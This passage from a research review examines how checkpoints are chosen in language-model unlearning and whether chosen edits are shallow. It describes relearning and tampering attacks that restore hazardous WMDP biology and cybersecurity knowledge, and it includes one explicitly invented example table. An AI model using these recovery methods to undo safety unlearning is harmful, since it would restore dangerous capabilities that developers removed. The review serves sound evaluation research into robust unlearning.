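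A perplexity limit can rule out checkpoints that produce gibberish and still allow one that has lost many facts. The checkpoint chosen for NPO on Llama met the limit with a perplexity of 82, but its accuracy on questions about related people, which unlearning was supposed to preserve, had fallen from 100 to 36.5 percent.

Maharjan and Liu also asked questions that described Musk without naming him. Before unlearning, Qwen named him in its written reasoning on all the questions selected for this test. The chosen Qwen checkpoints still did so on about nine in ten, but the researchers did not use these results to decide which checkpoints to keep.

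### Maximizing a combined score

Some researchers use a single number for both goals, so that a small loss of utility can buy more forgetting. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, calculate

$$\text{score} = -\log_{10}(\text{forget quality}) \times \text{percentage loss of model utility}$$

and choose the setting with the lowest score for each method on TOFU. They first discard runs that have barely forgotten anything, with a first factor above 12, and runs that have lost too much utility. The paper prints the utility condition as a loss below 50 percent, but its explanation makes sense only for losses above 50 percent.

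Multiplication can lead to odd choices. A model with a forget quality of 0.1 and a 2 percent loss of utility scores 2.0, while one with a forget quality of 0.5 and a 6 percent loss scores 1.8 and is selected, because lower scores are better. The selected model has lost three times as much utility for an improvement in forget quality that is usually considered unimportant, since both models already pass the 0.05 test.

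The score is unreliable when one factor is close to zero. The original model has lost no utility, so it gets a perfect 0 although it has forgotten nothing. The limit of 12 is meant to exclude such cases, but on the smallest TOFU task the original Llama-2-7B has a first factor of only 2.9, so the limit doesn't exclude it. One baseline applies ascent only to nouns, and its chosen run on this task had exactly the original model's forget quality and slightly higher utility. This gave it a score of −0.8, better than NPO's 0.2, even though NPO's forget quality was about 0.77. Koh and colleagues note the same problem on the 20-author task, where another baseline has the lowest score because its utility rose, despite poor forget quality.

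SemEval's average has a different weakness, because a high score on one component can make up for a very low one on another. The second-place team, ZJUKLAB, had the highest task score of the top five, 0.944, but a privacy score of 0.048. The harmonic mean, which TOFU uses for model utility, penalizes low scores more heavily. Applied to the published components, it would have put ZJUKLAB fourth among the five. It would also have given the official winner 0.65 and SHA256 0.52, so the disqualified model would have lost even without a floor.

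### Aiming for a target

Selecting for high forget quality penalizes both too much and too little forgetting, but requires a retain-only reference. SemEval's privacy score sets a target without one. It comes from a membership-inference attack, which uses the model's loss on a text to predict whether it was in the training data. The organizers compared Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with similar biographies the model was not trained on.

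They measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the score is

$$1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|.$$

This score is 1 when the attack can do no better than guess and 0 when it separates the two groups perfectly in either direction. The forget texts have unusually low loss if the model has forgotten too little, but they can have unusually high loss if it has forgotten too much, which makes them just as easy to identify.

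ZJUKLAB's score of 0.048 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low score as a sign that some of the information remained in the model's parameters. The score alone doesn't establish this, because excessive forgetting would produce the same score. The attack can detect traces of training, but it doesn't test whether the forgotten text can be recovered.

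On WMDP, Koh and colleagues set a target for utility instead. For each method, they chose a model with an MMLU accuracy near 35 percent, down from 45 percent before unlearning, to compare forgetting at a similar loss of utility. Accuracy on the biology questions then ranged from 36.5 to 40.6 percent across methods, compared with 53.0 percent originally. MMLU accuracy still varied from 34.3 to 36.2 percent, a sizable difference next to the four-point spread in biology accuracy.

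These models kept about 78 percent of their original MMLU accuracy on average. All of them would have met a 75 percent minimum like SemEval's, but none would have met the 95 percent minimum that Xiao and colleagues use. Published WMDP forget scores can therefore differ because of the utility requirement as well as the unlearning method.

### Shrinking the edit afterwards

A practitioner can also let a run go too far and then undo part of it. Wang and colleagues, in *Unlearning with Control* (2024), do this by mixing the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ with the original weights $\theta_0$:

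$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_u.$$

The mixed model is the unlearned model at $w = 1$ and the original model at $w = 0$. The calibration lowers $w$ until the mixed model's utility returns to the required level. This brings different unlearning methods to a similar level of utility, so their forget scores are easier to compare.

Subtracting the original weights from both sides gives

$$\theta_w - \theta_0 = w\,(\theta_u - \theta_0),$$

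so a mixing weight of 0.4 leaves exactly 40 percent of the change in every weight. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, the mixed model has 0.54. The overall distance from the original model also shrinks to 40 percent. For an adapter, where the change is already separate from the original weights, mixing just means multiplying that change by 0.4.

A model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights, so 40 percent of the forgetting won't necessarily remain. The forget score could return almost to its original value or hardly move. The practitioner has to measure it again at each mixing weight, but this needs no further training.

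Mixing scales down the whole edit, including changes made late in training, while early stopping keeps only the changes made up to the chosen step. The two would give the same model only if training moved the weights in a straight line.

ZJUKLAB used a related technique in the SemEval competition, merging two models that had been unlearned with different settings. The team hoped to balance one that had forgotten too much against one that had forgotten too little. The merged model's high task score suggests that this worked when measured by questioning the model, but its privacy score was among the worst of the top five.

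None of the rules described here uses a relearning attack or any other attempt to recover the unlearned knowledge when choosing the model, so it is unclear whether they favor shallow edits.

| What the rule does | Threshold or target | Source | Does recovery after an attack affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the model reproduces forget text no better than unseen text | Extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy at or below their averages on unseen text | Jang and colleagues | No |
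| Stops when few enough forget tokens dominate their alternatives | Share of at most 0.475 on TOFU, 0.55 on MUSE News, 0.10 on MUSE Books | Di Gennaro and colleagues | No; 4-bit rounding tested afterwards |
| Ranks eligible models by the average of task, privacy and MMLU scores | MMLU above 0.371, or 75% of the original (7B model only) | Ramakrishna and colleagues | No; membership inference counts, but does not attempt recovery |
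| Takes the best unlearning score above a utility floor | At least 95% of original utility | Xiao and colleagues | No |
| Takes the most forgetting below a perplexity limit | Utility perplexity below 100 | Maharjan and Liu | No; indirect questions asked afterwards |
| Minimizes the product of forget-quality shortfall and utility loss (TOFU) | Lowest product after excluding extreme runs | Koh and colleagues | No |
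| Matches utility across methods (WMDP) | MMLU near 35% | Koh and colleagues | No |
| Mixes original and unlearned weights | Utility back at the required level | Wang and colleagues | No |

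## How can one tell whether an edit is shallow?

An edit is deep if the forgotten knowledge is hard to bring back, and shallow if a little further training restores it. The direct test is a relearning attack, with the retain-only reference as the control:

$$\text{excess recovery} = S\big(A(\theta_u)\big) - S\big(A(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Here $A$ is the attack, $S$ is a forget score such as extraction strength, and $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the unlearned and reference models. The excess would be near zero if the edit had removed the knowledge, and is large if the edit is shallow.

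*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to define tamper resistance. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) also defines depth by recoverability, but measures it by copying internal activations between models instead of training them further. *GONE* (2026) instead calls an edit shallow if the model merely refuses to answer, and deep if the model also fails on paraphrases, reversed questions and multi-step questions about the same fact. An attack can still undo an edit that is deep in this sense.

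### Forget scores before and after an attack

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters forget authors in the TOFU dataset. They then trained each unlearned model for one epoch on the retain set, the forget set, or both. One method they tested, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations on forget text toward a random direction while keeping those on retain text close to their original values.

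On the larger model, with 20 authors to forget, RMU lowered extraction strength to 0.034. The retain-only reference scored 0.063, so by this measure RMU had forgotten more than enough. Training on the retain set alone raised RMU's score to 0.058, and training on the forget set alone raised it to 0.075. The reference scored 0.064 and 0.075 after the same training, so RMU would have passed both tests. Training on both sets together raised RMU's score to 0.810 but left the reference at 0.075.

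A model can retain the knowledge even after it has stopped working. On the smaller model, gradient ascent on the same task cut extraction strength to 0.033 and model utility to zero. One epoch of training on the retain set, with no forget examples, raised utility to 0.596 and extraction strength to 0.392, while the reference stayed at 0.059.

The measured depth of an edit also depends heavily on the attack. On the smaller model, Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ recovered almost nothing from any method, while one of 10⁻⁴ badly damaged every model. Plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than the usual AdamW, also recovered nothing. They therefore count only settings in which at least one method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, since an attack that fails against every method cannot distinguish deep edits from shallow ones.

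Long attacks are also harder to interpret than short ones. Chen and colleagues' combined attack trains on the same forget questions they use for scoring, so part of the recovery may be new learning. On the 20-author task, such learning raised the reference model's extraction strength from 0.060 to only 0.068 after one epoch, but to 0.365 after ten.

### The weight-distance hypothesis

Siddiqui and colleagues propose that an unlearned model is easy to restore if its weights are still close to the original ones. They measure closeness by the L2 distance,

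$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2},$$

which squares the change in every weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The experiments use small image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, which take little compute to retrain. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, chosen to be unusual because a retrained classifier would recognize ordinary ones anyway. The retrained classifier got about half of these unusual pictures right.

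The attack was ten epochs of training on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forget pictures, with accuracy measured on the remaining forget pictures. Several methods had brought accuracy down to about 50 percent, as retraining had. With no forget pictures, the attack raised their accuracy to nearly 100 percent but hardly changed the retrained classifier's. These methods work on the classifier's outputs or internal activations, and they had moved the weights only a little. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set had moved them further, and accuracy recovered less.

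That pattern alone is weak evidence, because the methods differ in many ways besides distance. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods that increase the distance from the original weights. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the classifier by training it on the retain set. A second method adds a training loss term that pushes the weights away from their original values. Both resisted the attack much better than the existing methods. After one epoch of repair, Weight Distortion had a forget accuracy of 43.5 percent, which the retain-only attack raised to 61 percent. Plain retain-set training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, needed 100 epochs to get a similar result, with 42 percent before the attack and 66 percent after.

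The methods that resisted best generally had the lowest test accuracy. After that one epoch, Weight Distortion classified 84 percent of new pictures correctly, compared with 94 percent for a classifier that had barely changed.

A second diagnostic, linear mode connectivity, mixes the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions and checks whether accuracy drops in between. A drop means that the two models lie in separate low-loss regions, as the original and retrained classifiers do. Siddiqui and colleagues tried both diagnostics and found distance the more reliable predictor. Chen and colleagues applied the mixing test to TOFU and found no drop for any of 42 checkpoints from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and their own pruning method, so the test could not rank them.

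The distance results also have an exception. On ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, the method that explicitly increases distance became vulnerable to relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the smaller model's settings and suspect that this caused the vulnerability.

### Distance in language models

Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on TOFU by comparing the usual methods with pruning, which sets selected weights to exactly zero. Selective pruning (SP) removes whole neurons, and their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), removes individual weights. The table gives averages over the three TOFU forget sets for the 1-billion-parameter model. The attack is one epoch of training on the forget and retain sets together.

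| Model | L2 distance from original | Extraction strength before attack | Extraction strength after attack | Model utility before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only reference | 3.0 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| SP | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
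| FRP, milder setting | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
| FRP, stronger setting | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The pruned models moved more than a hundred times as far as most of the others and recovered less, which fits the hypothesis. But the retain-only reference recovers least of all at a distance of only 3, so removal doesn't require a distance of 100. The reference is this close to the original because the two differ only by a brief fine-tuning run. Some minimum distance may still be needed, since the four methods that adjust weights by gradient descent or ascent all stopped well short of 3.

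Distance doesn't explain the differences among those four methods. NPO and RMU moved the model almost equally far, yet extraction strength rose by 0.205 after NPO and by 0.637 after RMU. Results were similar for the 3-billion-parameter model, with a distance of 1.51 and a rise of 0.198 for NPO, and a distance of 1.49 and a rise of 0.700 for RMU.

The distance an edit moves a model's weights can mislead, because even faint random noise adds up to a long distance in a large model. Adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $N$ weights moves the model by about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. Chen and colleagues added noise with $\sigma = 0.004$ to the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-14B, which hold roughly 10 billion weights. This moved the model by 404, compared with 443 for FRP.

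The noisy model had hardly unlearned anything. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 56.2 percent, compared with 58.3 percent originally and 42.9 percent after FRP. Training on the retain set then lowered the noisy model's accuracy by another 2.7 points. Judged only by distance, or only by the change during the attack, the noise would seem about as robust as FRP, even though the attack had almost no forgotten knowledge to recover.

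This is a good argument against using distance alone, but a weaker one against the methods Siddiqui and colleagues built. Weight Distortion also starts with random noise, but it then trains on the retain set, so the classifier regains its general ability without seeing the forget pictures again. The resulting classifier did forget them. Chen and colleagues left out this retraining. An attacker who trains on the retain set does something similar, though their attack lasted only one epoch and the noise on Qwen was weaker.

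### Which weights the edit changes

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness depends on which weights an edit changes. In a linear layer, the weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input channel $j$, whose activation is $x_j$, and contributes to output $i$. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gradient at the output. If a channel is silent on the attacker's text, $x_j$ is zero and training cannot change the weights attached to it. An edit to weights that matter only for forget text should therefore survive an attack that uses only retain text. The argument weakens if the attacker also has forget text, because that text activates the same channels again.

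The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) measures how closely an edit fits this description. It takes the average size of each channel's activations on forget text, $x_j^f$, and on retain text, $x_j^r$, and gives every weight two importance scores:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change in each weight, then

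$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights, regardless of the edit's overall size. A high FRAG means the edit concentrates on weights that matter for forget text and avoids those that matter for retain text.

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's channel is twice as active on forget text as on retain text, and the second's is twice as active on retain text as on forget text. Then $F = (2, 0.5)$ and $R = (0.5, 2)$. An edit that changes only the first weight has a FRAG of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73, while one that changes both equally has a FRAG of 0.86 − 0.86 = 0. Subtracting the retain cosine is essential for detecting random damage, because a uniform change overlaps somewhat with everything. The noise in Qwen had a forget cosine of about 0.38, higher than FRP's 0.22, but it overlapped nearly as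 much with the retain weights. Its FRAG was therefore only 0.004, compared with 0.092 for FRP.

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 TOFU checkpoints, excluding broken and noisy models. The rank correlation with recovery under the combined attack was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher FRAG always went with less recovery. They report that FRAG's correlation was still −0.74 without the FRP checkpoints, so the result shouldn't depend on FRAG favoring FRP, which was designed around the same idea.

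The paper's values for individual checkpoints support a weaker claim. Correlations recalculated from them match the reported −0.36 for distance, but FRAG's is only about −0.6, or about −0.3 without FRP. Rounding is too small to explain the gap from the reported FRAG figure. FRAG still does better than distance on this calculation, but much of its advantage seems to come from separating pruned models from the rest.

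Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG does not distinguish well among dense methods, which change nearly all the weights a little, such as gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO. On the smaller model, the average FRAG values of these methods and RMU lie between 0 and 0.00004, and they rank the four in exactly the wrong order. RMU has the highest value but recovers the most, while NPO has the lowest value but recovers the least. The differences are so small that the order may mean nothing. Either way, FRAG is little help to a developer choosing among checkpoints from an NPO run.

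The pruning experiments give better evidence that the choice of individual weights matters. FRP scores the weights in each row of a layer, favoring those that are large and important for forget text and penalizing those important for retain text, and sets the top few percent to zero. Chen and colleagues compared it with SP in the same feed-forward blocks. Removing 5 percent of the weights with SP moved the model by 120, left a utility of 0.499 and let extraction strength rise by 0.144 under the combined attack. Removing 1.5 percent with FRP moved the model by 89, left a similar utility of 0.483 and let extraction strength rise by 0.079. Depth in this sense is unrelated to whether an edit changes early or late layers, and two edits to the same layers can differ greatly in how well they resist recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues leave open whether some layers matter more than others.

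FRP's robustness comes with a loss of utility. In the stronger setting, FRP reduced TOFU model utility to 0.384, about 64 percent of the reference's level. On Qwen, it reduced MMLU accuracy from 78.8 to 66.8 percent, while RMU kept it at 78.2. This loss does not fully explain FRP's robustness, because Chen and colleagues compared FRP with RMU checkpoints of about the same utility and found that FRP recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less. FRP slowed recovery but did not prevent it, so it does not amount to removal. After ten epochs of the combined attack on the 20-author task, its extraction strength had reached 0.752, compared with 0.820 for NPO, 0.999 for RMU and 0.365 for the reference.

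### What a developer could test at every checkpoint

Chen and colleagues' shortest relearning attack took about 30 minutes on the 1-billion-parameter model and over an hour on the 14-billion one. Computing FRAG took 25 seconds on the smaller model and about four minutes on the larger. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning runs for each unlearning method. If a developer used that many runs to tune one method on the smaller model and saved ten checkpoints from each, attacking all 270 checkpoints would take about 135 hours on one graphics card, while computing FRAG for them would take less than two.

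Missing data, as well as cost, limits how developers can choose a checkpoint. Dorna and colleagues recommend that developers use only measures available during development, namely forget scores on the target data and general utility. This rules out forget quality and membership inference, which need a reference model trained only on the retained data or a matching set of unseen text. Developers who could train that reference model would not need unlearning. Dorna and colleagues consider repeated testing on the forget set acceptable because the aim is to erase that particular data, whereas ordinary machine learning keeps test data separate to measure how a model handles new cases.

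Dorna and colleagues tuned each method on the harmonic mean of its forget and utility scores, and their results show a drawback of this rule. If they had used the same mean for the final ranking, GradDiff would have come first with 0.87. The retain-only reference would have scored 0.47, below six of the eight methods, because its forget score is 0.31. When they added a privacy score that compares each model with the reference, GradDiff dropped to last place with 0.009. A threshold based on unseen text, like the one Jang and colleagues use, would be available during development and would discourage such excessive forgetting.

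The rule allows relearning attacks, since a developer already has the weights, the forget set and the retain set, and can hold back some forget examples for scoring. Dorna and colleagues object that attacks need access to the weights, but this applies mainly to outside auditors. A developer needs the reference to decide whether knowledge has been removed, but not to compare how much the same attack recovers from two checkpoints. The compute required is a more serious objection, although Dorna and colleagues ran relearning on roughly 400 models with 1 billion parameters each.

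Researchers have tested which ordinary forget metrics can be trusted. They call a metric faithful if it separates models that have the knowledge from models that lack it. To test this, they trained 30 models with the TOFU forget facts, presented as questions, paraphrases or biographies, and 30 models without them. They then used the AUC to measure how well each metric separates the two groups. The truth ratio scored 0.95, extraction strength 0.92 and ROUGE 0.79.

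A metric is robust if its verdict survives later changes to the model. For relearning, Dorna and colleagues trained the unlearned models and the reference on the forget set for one epoch and calculated

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\ 1\right).$$

A value of 1 means that the unlearned model regained the facts no faster than the reference learned them. The test covered only models that had lost at most 20 percent of their utility and counted as unlearned under the metric, since a developer might release those. Extraction strength scored 0.68 on this test, ROUGE 0.48 and the truth ratio 0.43. The probability of a paraphrased answer scored 0.98, but its faithfulness was only 0.71. A second robustness test rounds the weights to 4 bits. Extraction strength scores highest only on that test, but it ranks best overall because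 it scores fairly high on faithfulness and both robustness tests.

These scores describe how a metric performs across a large pool of models, so the metric can still be wrong about any one checkpoint. RMU scored 0.034 on extraction strength, the best-ranked metric, and then recovered to 0.810. Membership inference is not a reliable substitute. In the image experiments, a simple version of the attack did little better than guessing on SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, at 51.6 and 55.0 percent accuracy, even though training on the retain set restored nearly all of what both methods had seemed to forget.

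For gradient ascent and NPO, no score that takes little compute can yet substitute for actually attacking the model. A developer could save time by attacking only a shortlist of checkpoints with good forget and utility scores, but this helps only if the shortlist includes a checkpoint with a deep edit.

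## Does selecting on utility and forget scores favor the shallowest edit?

A selection rule that ignores recovery could still choose a deep edit by chance, but selecting on utility and forget scores would systematically favor shallow edits if three premises hold. First, many edits of different depths pass the same forget metric. Second, deeper edits within a training run reduce utility more. Third, once a checkpoint passes the metric, the rule either ends the run or favors the passing checkpoint with the highest utility. The chosen edit would then be among the shallowest that pass.

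More precisely, let $F(t)$, $U(t)$ and $D(t)$ be the forget score, utility and depth of the checkpoint saved at step $t$, and let $P$ be the set of checkpoints whose forget score is at or below the pass mark. If utility always falls as depth rises within $P$, then

$$\arg\max_{t \in P} U(t) = \arg\min_{t \in P} D(t),$$

so the passing checkpoint with the highest utility is also the shallowest. A first-pass rule, which stops at the earliest checkpoint in $P$, needs a different assumption. Utility doesn't have to fall at all, as long as depth grows with training.

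Experiments support the premise that edits with passing utility and forget scores differ in depth, at least between methods. The premise about the selection rule is true by definition for some rules and false for others. The link between depth and lost utility is mostly assumed, because researchers usually report attacks on one chosen model per run, which doesn't show how depth changes between checkpoints.

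### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Recovery is the forget score after a relearning attack, so a lower value means a deeper edit.

| Step (invented data) | Forget score | Utility | Recovery after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Suppose the pass mark is a forget score of 0.30, which four checkpoints meet. Step 40 is the earliest of the four and has the highest utility, so a developer would choose it whether they stopped at the first pass or took the passing checkpoint with the highest utility. It is also the easiest of the four to undo.

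A combined score instead favors step 60. The harmonic mean of utility and one minus the forget score is 0.52, 0.65, 0.68, 0.64 and 0.56 for the five checkpoints. If a developer instead wants the lowest forget score among checkpoints with utility above 0.35, all five qualify. Steps 80 and 100 tie at 0.05, and if utility breaks the tie, the choice is step 80, so none of the rules selects step 100, the deepest edit.

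Small changes to the table or the floor can change which step a rule selects. If a retain term had brought utility back to 0.61 by step 100, the highest-utility rule would select step 100, while the first-pass rule would still select step 40. If the forget score at step 100 were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the floor rule would also select step 100, because there would be no tie to break. The floor rule would select step 60 with a floor of 0.50 and step 40 with a floor of 0.58.

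The combined score depends on how much forgetting each loss of utility buys. Writing $G = 1 - F$ for the amount of forgetting, the harmonic mean is $H = 2UG/(U+G)$, and a small change in it is

$$dH = \frac{2}{(U+G)^2}\left(U^2\, dG + G^2\, dU\right).$$

Further training therefore raises $H$ only while the gain in forgetting, weighted by $U^2$, exceeds the loss of utility, weighted by $G^2$. Between steps 40 and 60, forgetting improves by 0.18 and utility falls by 0.05, so $H$ rises. Between steps 60 and 80, forgetting improves by 0.05 and utility falls by 0.07, so $H$ falls. Once the forget score stops improving, any loss of utility lowers $H$, even if training is still making the edit deeper.

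The claim therefore holds exactly for first-pass rules, if depth grows with training. It is weaker for combined scores, which can favor going well past the pass mark. For floor rules it holds only once the forget metric has stopped falling, since until then they favor more forgetting. Forget metrics commonly reach that point, because a four-option test has little room below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and extraction strength cannot go below zero.

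Depth and lost utility won't be as closely related among real candidates as among these five, because developers choose among runs with different settings as well as among steps. A weaker link would still cause some bias. Suppose utility and depth follow a joint normal distribution among $n$ passing candidates, with correlation $r$. The expected depth of the candidate with the highest utility is then $r e_n$ standard deviations from the average, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For the 27 tuning runs that Dorna and colleagues allow each method, $e_n$ is about 2, so a correlation of −0.3 would make the chosen edit about 0.6 standard deviations shallower than average. A correlation of zero would cause no bias, and a positive one would favor deeper edits.

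### Edits that pass the same test differ in depth

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They made Llama 3.1 8B forget the facts behind 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions from WMDP. They then attacked the unlearned model by training it on 80 percent of those facts, and tested it on the other 20 percent.

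The researchers compared two versions of a method that disrupts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks on forget text. The second version excludes the most heavily used directions in those outputs from the forget loss. They saved a checkpoint of each version after every epoch, attacked all of them, and picked pairs with nearly the same forget accuracy and similar damage to general language modeling. After the attack, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 38.9 percent for the first version and 32.6 percent for the second. On biology, it was 29.6 and 25.4 percent.

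These gaps are modest for such small tests, which use a fifth of the questions, about 41 in cybersecurity and 29 in biology. The researchers also chose how many directions to exclude partly based on accuracy after the attack, which gives the second version some advantage, although most of the other values they tried gave similar results.

Differences between less similar methods are much larger. The next table gives the same study's cybersecurity results. WikiText loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary encyclopedia text, relative to the original model. The runs labeled gradient ascent in the paper include a retain loss, so they appear here as GradDiff.

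| Method | MMLU (%) | WikiText loss | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 1.000 | 57.6 | – |
| GradDiff | 61.3 | 1.503 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 60.6 | 1.578 | 23.9 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 52.8 | 1.207 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Feed-forward disruption | 65.0 | 1.001 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| The same, without the most-used directions | 64.7 | 1.001 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

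GradDiff and the last method in the table both lower accuracy to close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The attack then restores GradDiff's accuracy almost to the original model's but raises the other method's by less than six points. The two edits would seem equally successful if accuracy were measured only before the attack.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a similar spread. Most of the methods it tests bring accuracy on the forget set below 0.4 (guessing would give about 0.35). After one epoch of training on similar but distinct data, most have forget-set accuracy above 0.45, while the paper's own method stays below 0.4 after five epochs.

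These comparisons are all between methods or versions of a method. The selection argument depends on a narrower claim, that checkpoints from the same run can pass the same test and still differ in depth. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) comes closer to showing this. It tests a method called JensUn after 200 and 400 training steps, then fine-tunes the models on unrelated data or on the retain set. Only the 400-step model stays unlearned, with a forget accuracy of 3 percent after either kind of fine-tuning.

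### Does a deeper edit cost more utility?

Some results suggest that selecting on utility and forget scores favors the shallowest edit. When Chen and colleagues pruned more weights, their models recovered less under attack but had lower utility. In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, the image classifiers that best resisted relearning generally had the lowest test accuracy. But a model can also lose utility through damage that doesn't hinder recovery.

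Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama 3 forget hazardous biology. They saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints per method and subjected each to 11 attacks, six of which alter the model's weights or internal activations. The fine-tuning attacks take at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples. For each method, they then reported the checkpoint with the highest value of

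$$S = \frac{\big[W(\theta_0) - W(\theta_u)\big] - \big[V(\theta_0) - V(\theta_u)\big]}{W(\theta_0) - 0.25}.$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, $V$ is a weighted average of three utility tests, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the original and unlearned models. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that scores at chance on the biology questions and has lost no utility. MT-Bench makes up half of $V$ because it also measures fluency.

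| Chosen checkpoint | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after strongest tampering attack (%) | MT-Bench | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Representation Rerouting (RR) | 26 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |

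GradDiff and TAR have lost about the same amount of utility, and both often produce broken text. TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, is the deepest edit in the study, while GradDiff recovers nearly everything it unlearned. This suggests that depth and lost utility are not tightly linked, since otherwise both models should have been hard to restore.

The results from Xiao, Xu and colleagues are even less favorable to the premise. GradDiff and NPO raised WikiText loss by more than 50 percent, and the models regained almost all of the forgotten knowledge. The two feed-forward methods raised the loss by 0.1 percent, and their models regained much less. The edits that most damaged language modeling were therefore the shallowest of those tested here. Dorna and colleagues likewise found that forget metrics were less robust to 4-bit rounding when the evaluation included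 models that had lost over 20 percent of their utility.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues also offer an explanation for damage without depth. They break the feed-forward outputs on forget text into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. A few components account for most of the variation, and ordinary forget losses change those the most. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of a change along component $k$ that an attack reverses is approximately

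$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T_r$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. The attack therefore quickly reverses changes along the high-variance components, while changes along the others mostly survive. In Llama 3.1, the measured share was often above 90 percent for the dominant components.

The size of the edit doesn't appear in this formula. If an attack reverses 95 percent of a change, doubling the change raises what survives from 5 to 10 percent of the original amount. It also moves the model twice as far from where it started, in directions that the model uses for other text. On this account, pushing harder along the same directions adds some depth but greatly reduces utility, while changing different directions can add depth with almost no loss of utility. The researchers acknowledge that the linear model holds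 only for fairly small amounts of training, so it may not describe a run that has badly damaged the model.

Two other papers report added depth with little or no loss of utility. *RepSelect* (2026) restricts updates to directions specific to the forget text. At matched general capability, its reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning is 4 to 40 times larger than that of the strongest baselines. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, JensUn's utility score was 0.48 after 200 steps and 0.53 after 400, where 0.5 is ideal. The longer run was more robust, so the edit deepened while utility held steady. Maximizing utility would have given a developer no reason to avoid the deeper edit, although stopping as soon as the model passed could have missed it.

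The relation may also differ between datasets and attacks. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resist relearning on related text better than RMU and RR do. Chen and colleagues' results for NPO and RMU on TOFU agree. But Che and colleagues found GradDiff's unlearning easier to reverse than RMU's, as did Xiao, Xu and colleagues. Because the ranking of the methods changes between studies, no single comparison is enough to infer a general link between depth and utility.

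This evidence doesn't settle whether edits deepen during an ordinary GradDiff or NPO run. A method's edits can be shallow overall and still get slightly deeper with every step, while the model becomes less useful. The checkpoints Che and colleagues saved would allow a direct test, since they cover each run from early to late and the team attacked all of them. But their published analysis mostly pools the models to study how different attacks relate to one another.

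### Which way do the rules push in practice?

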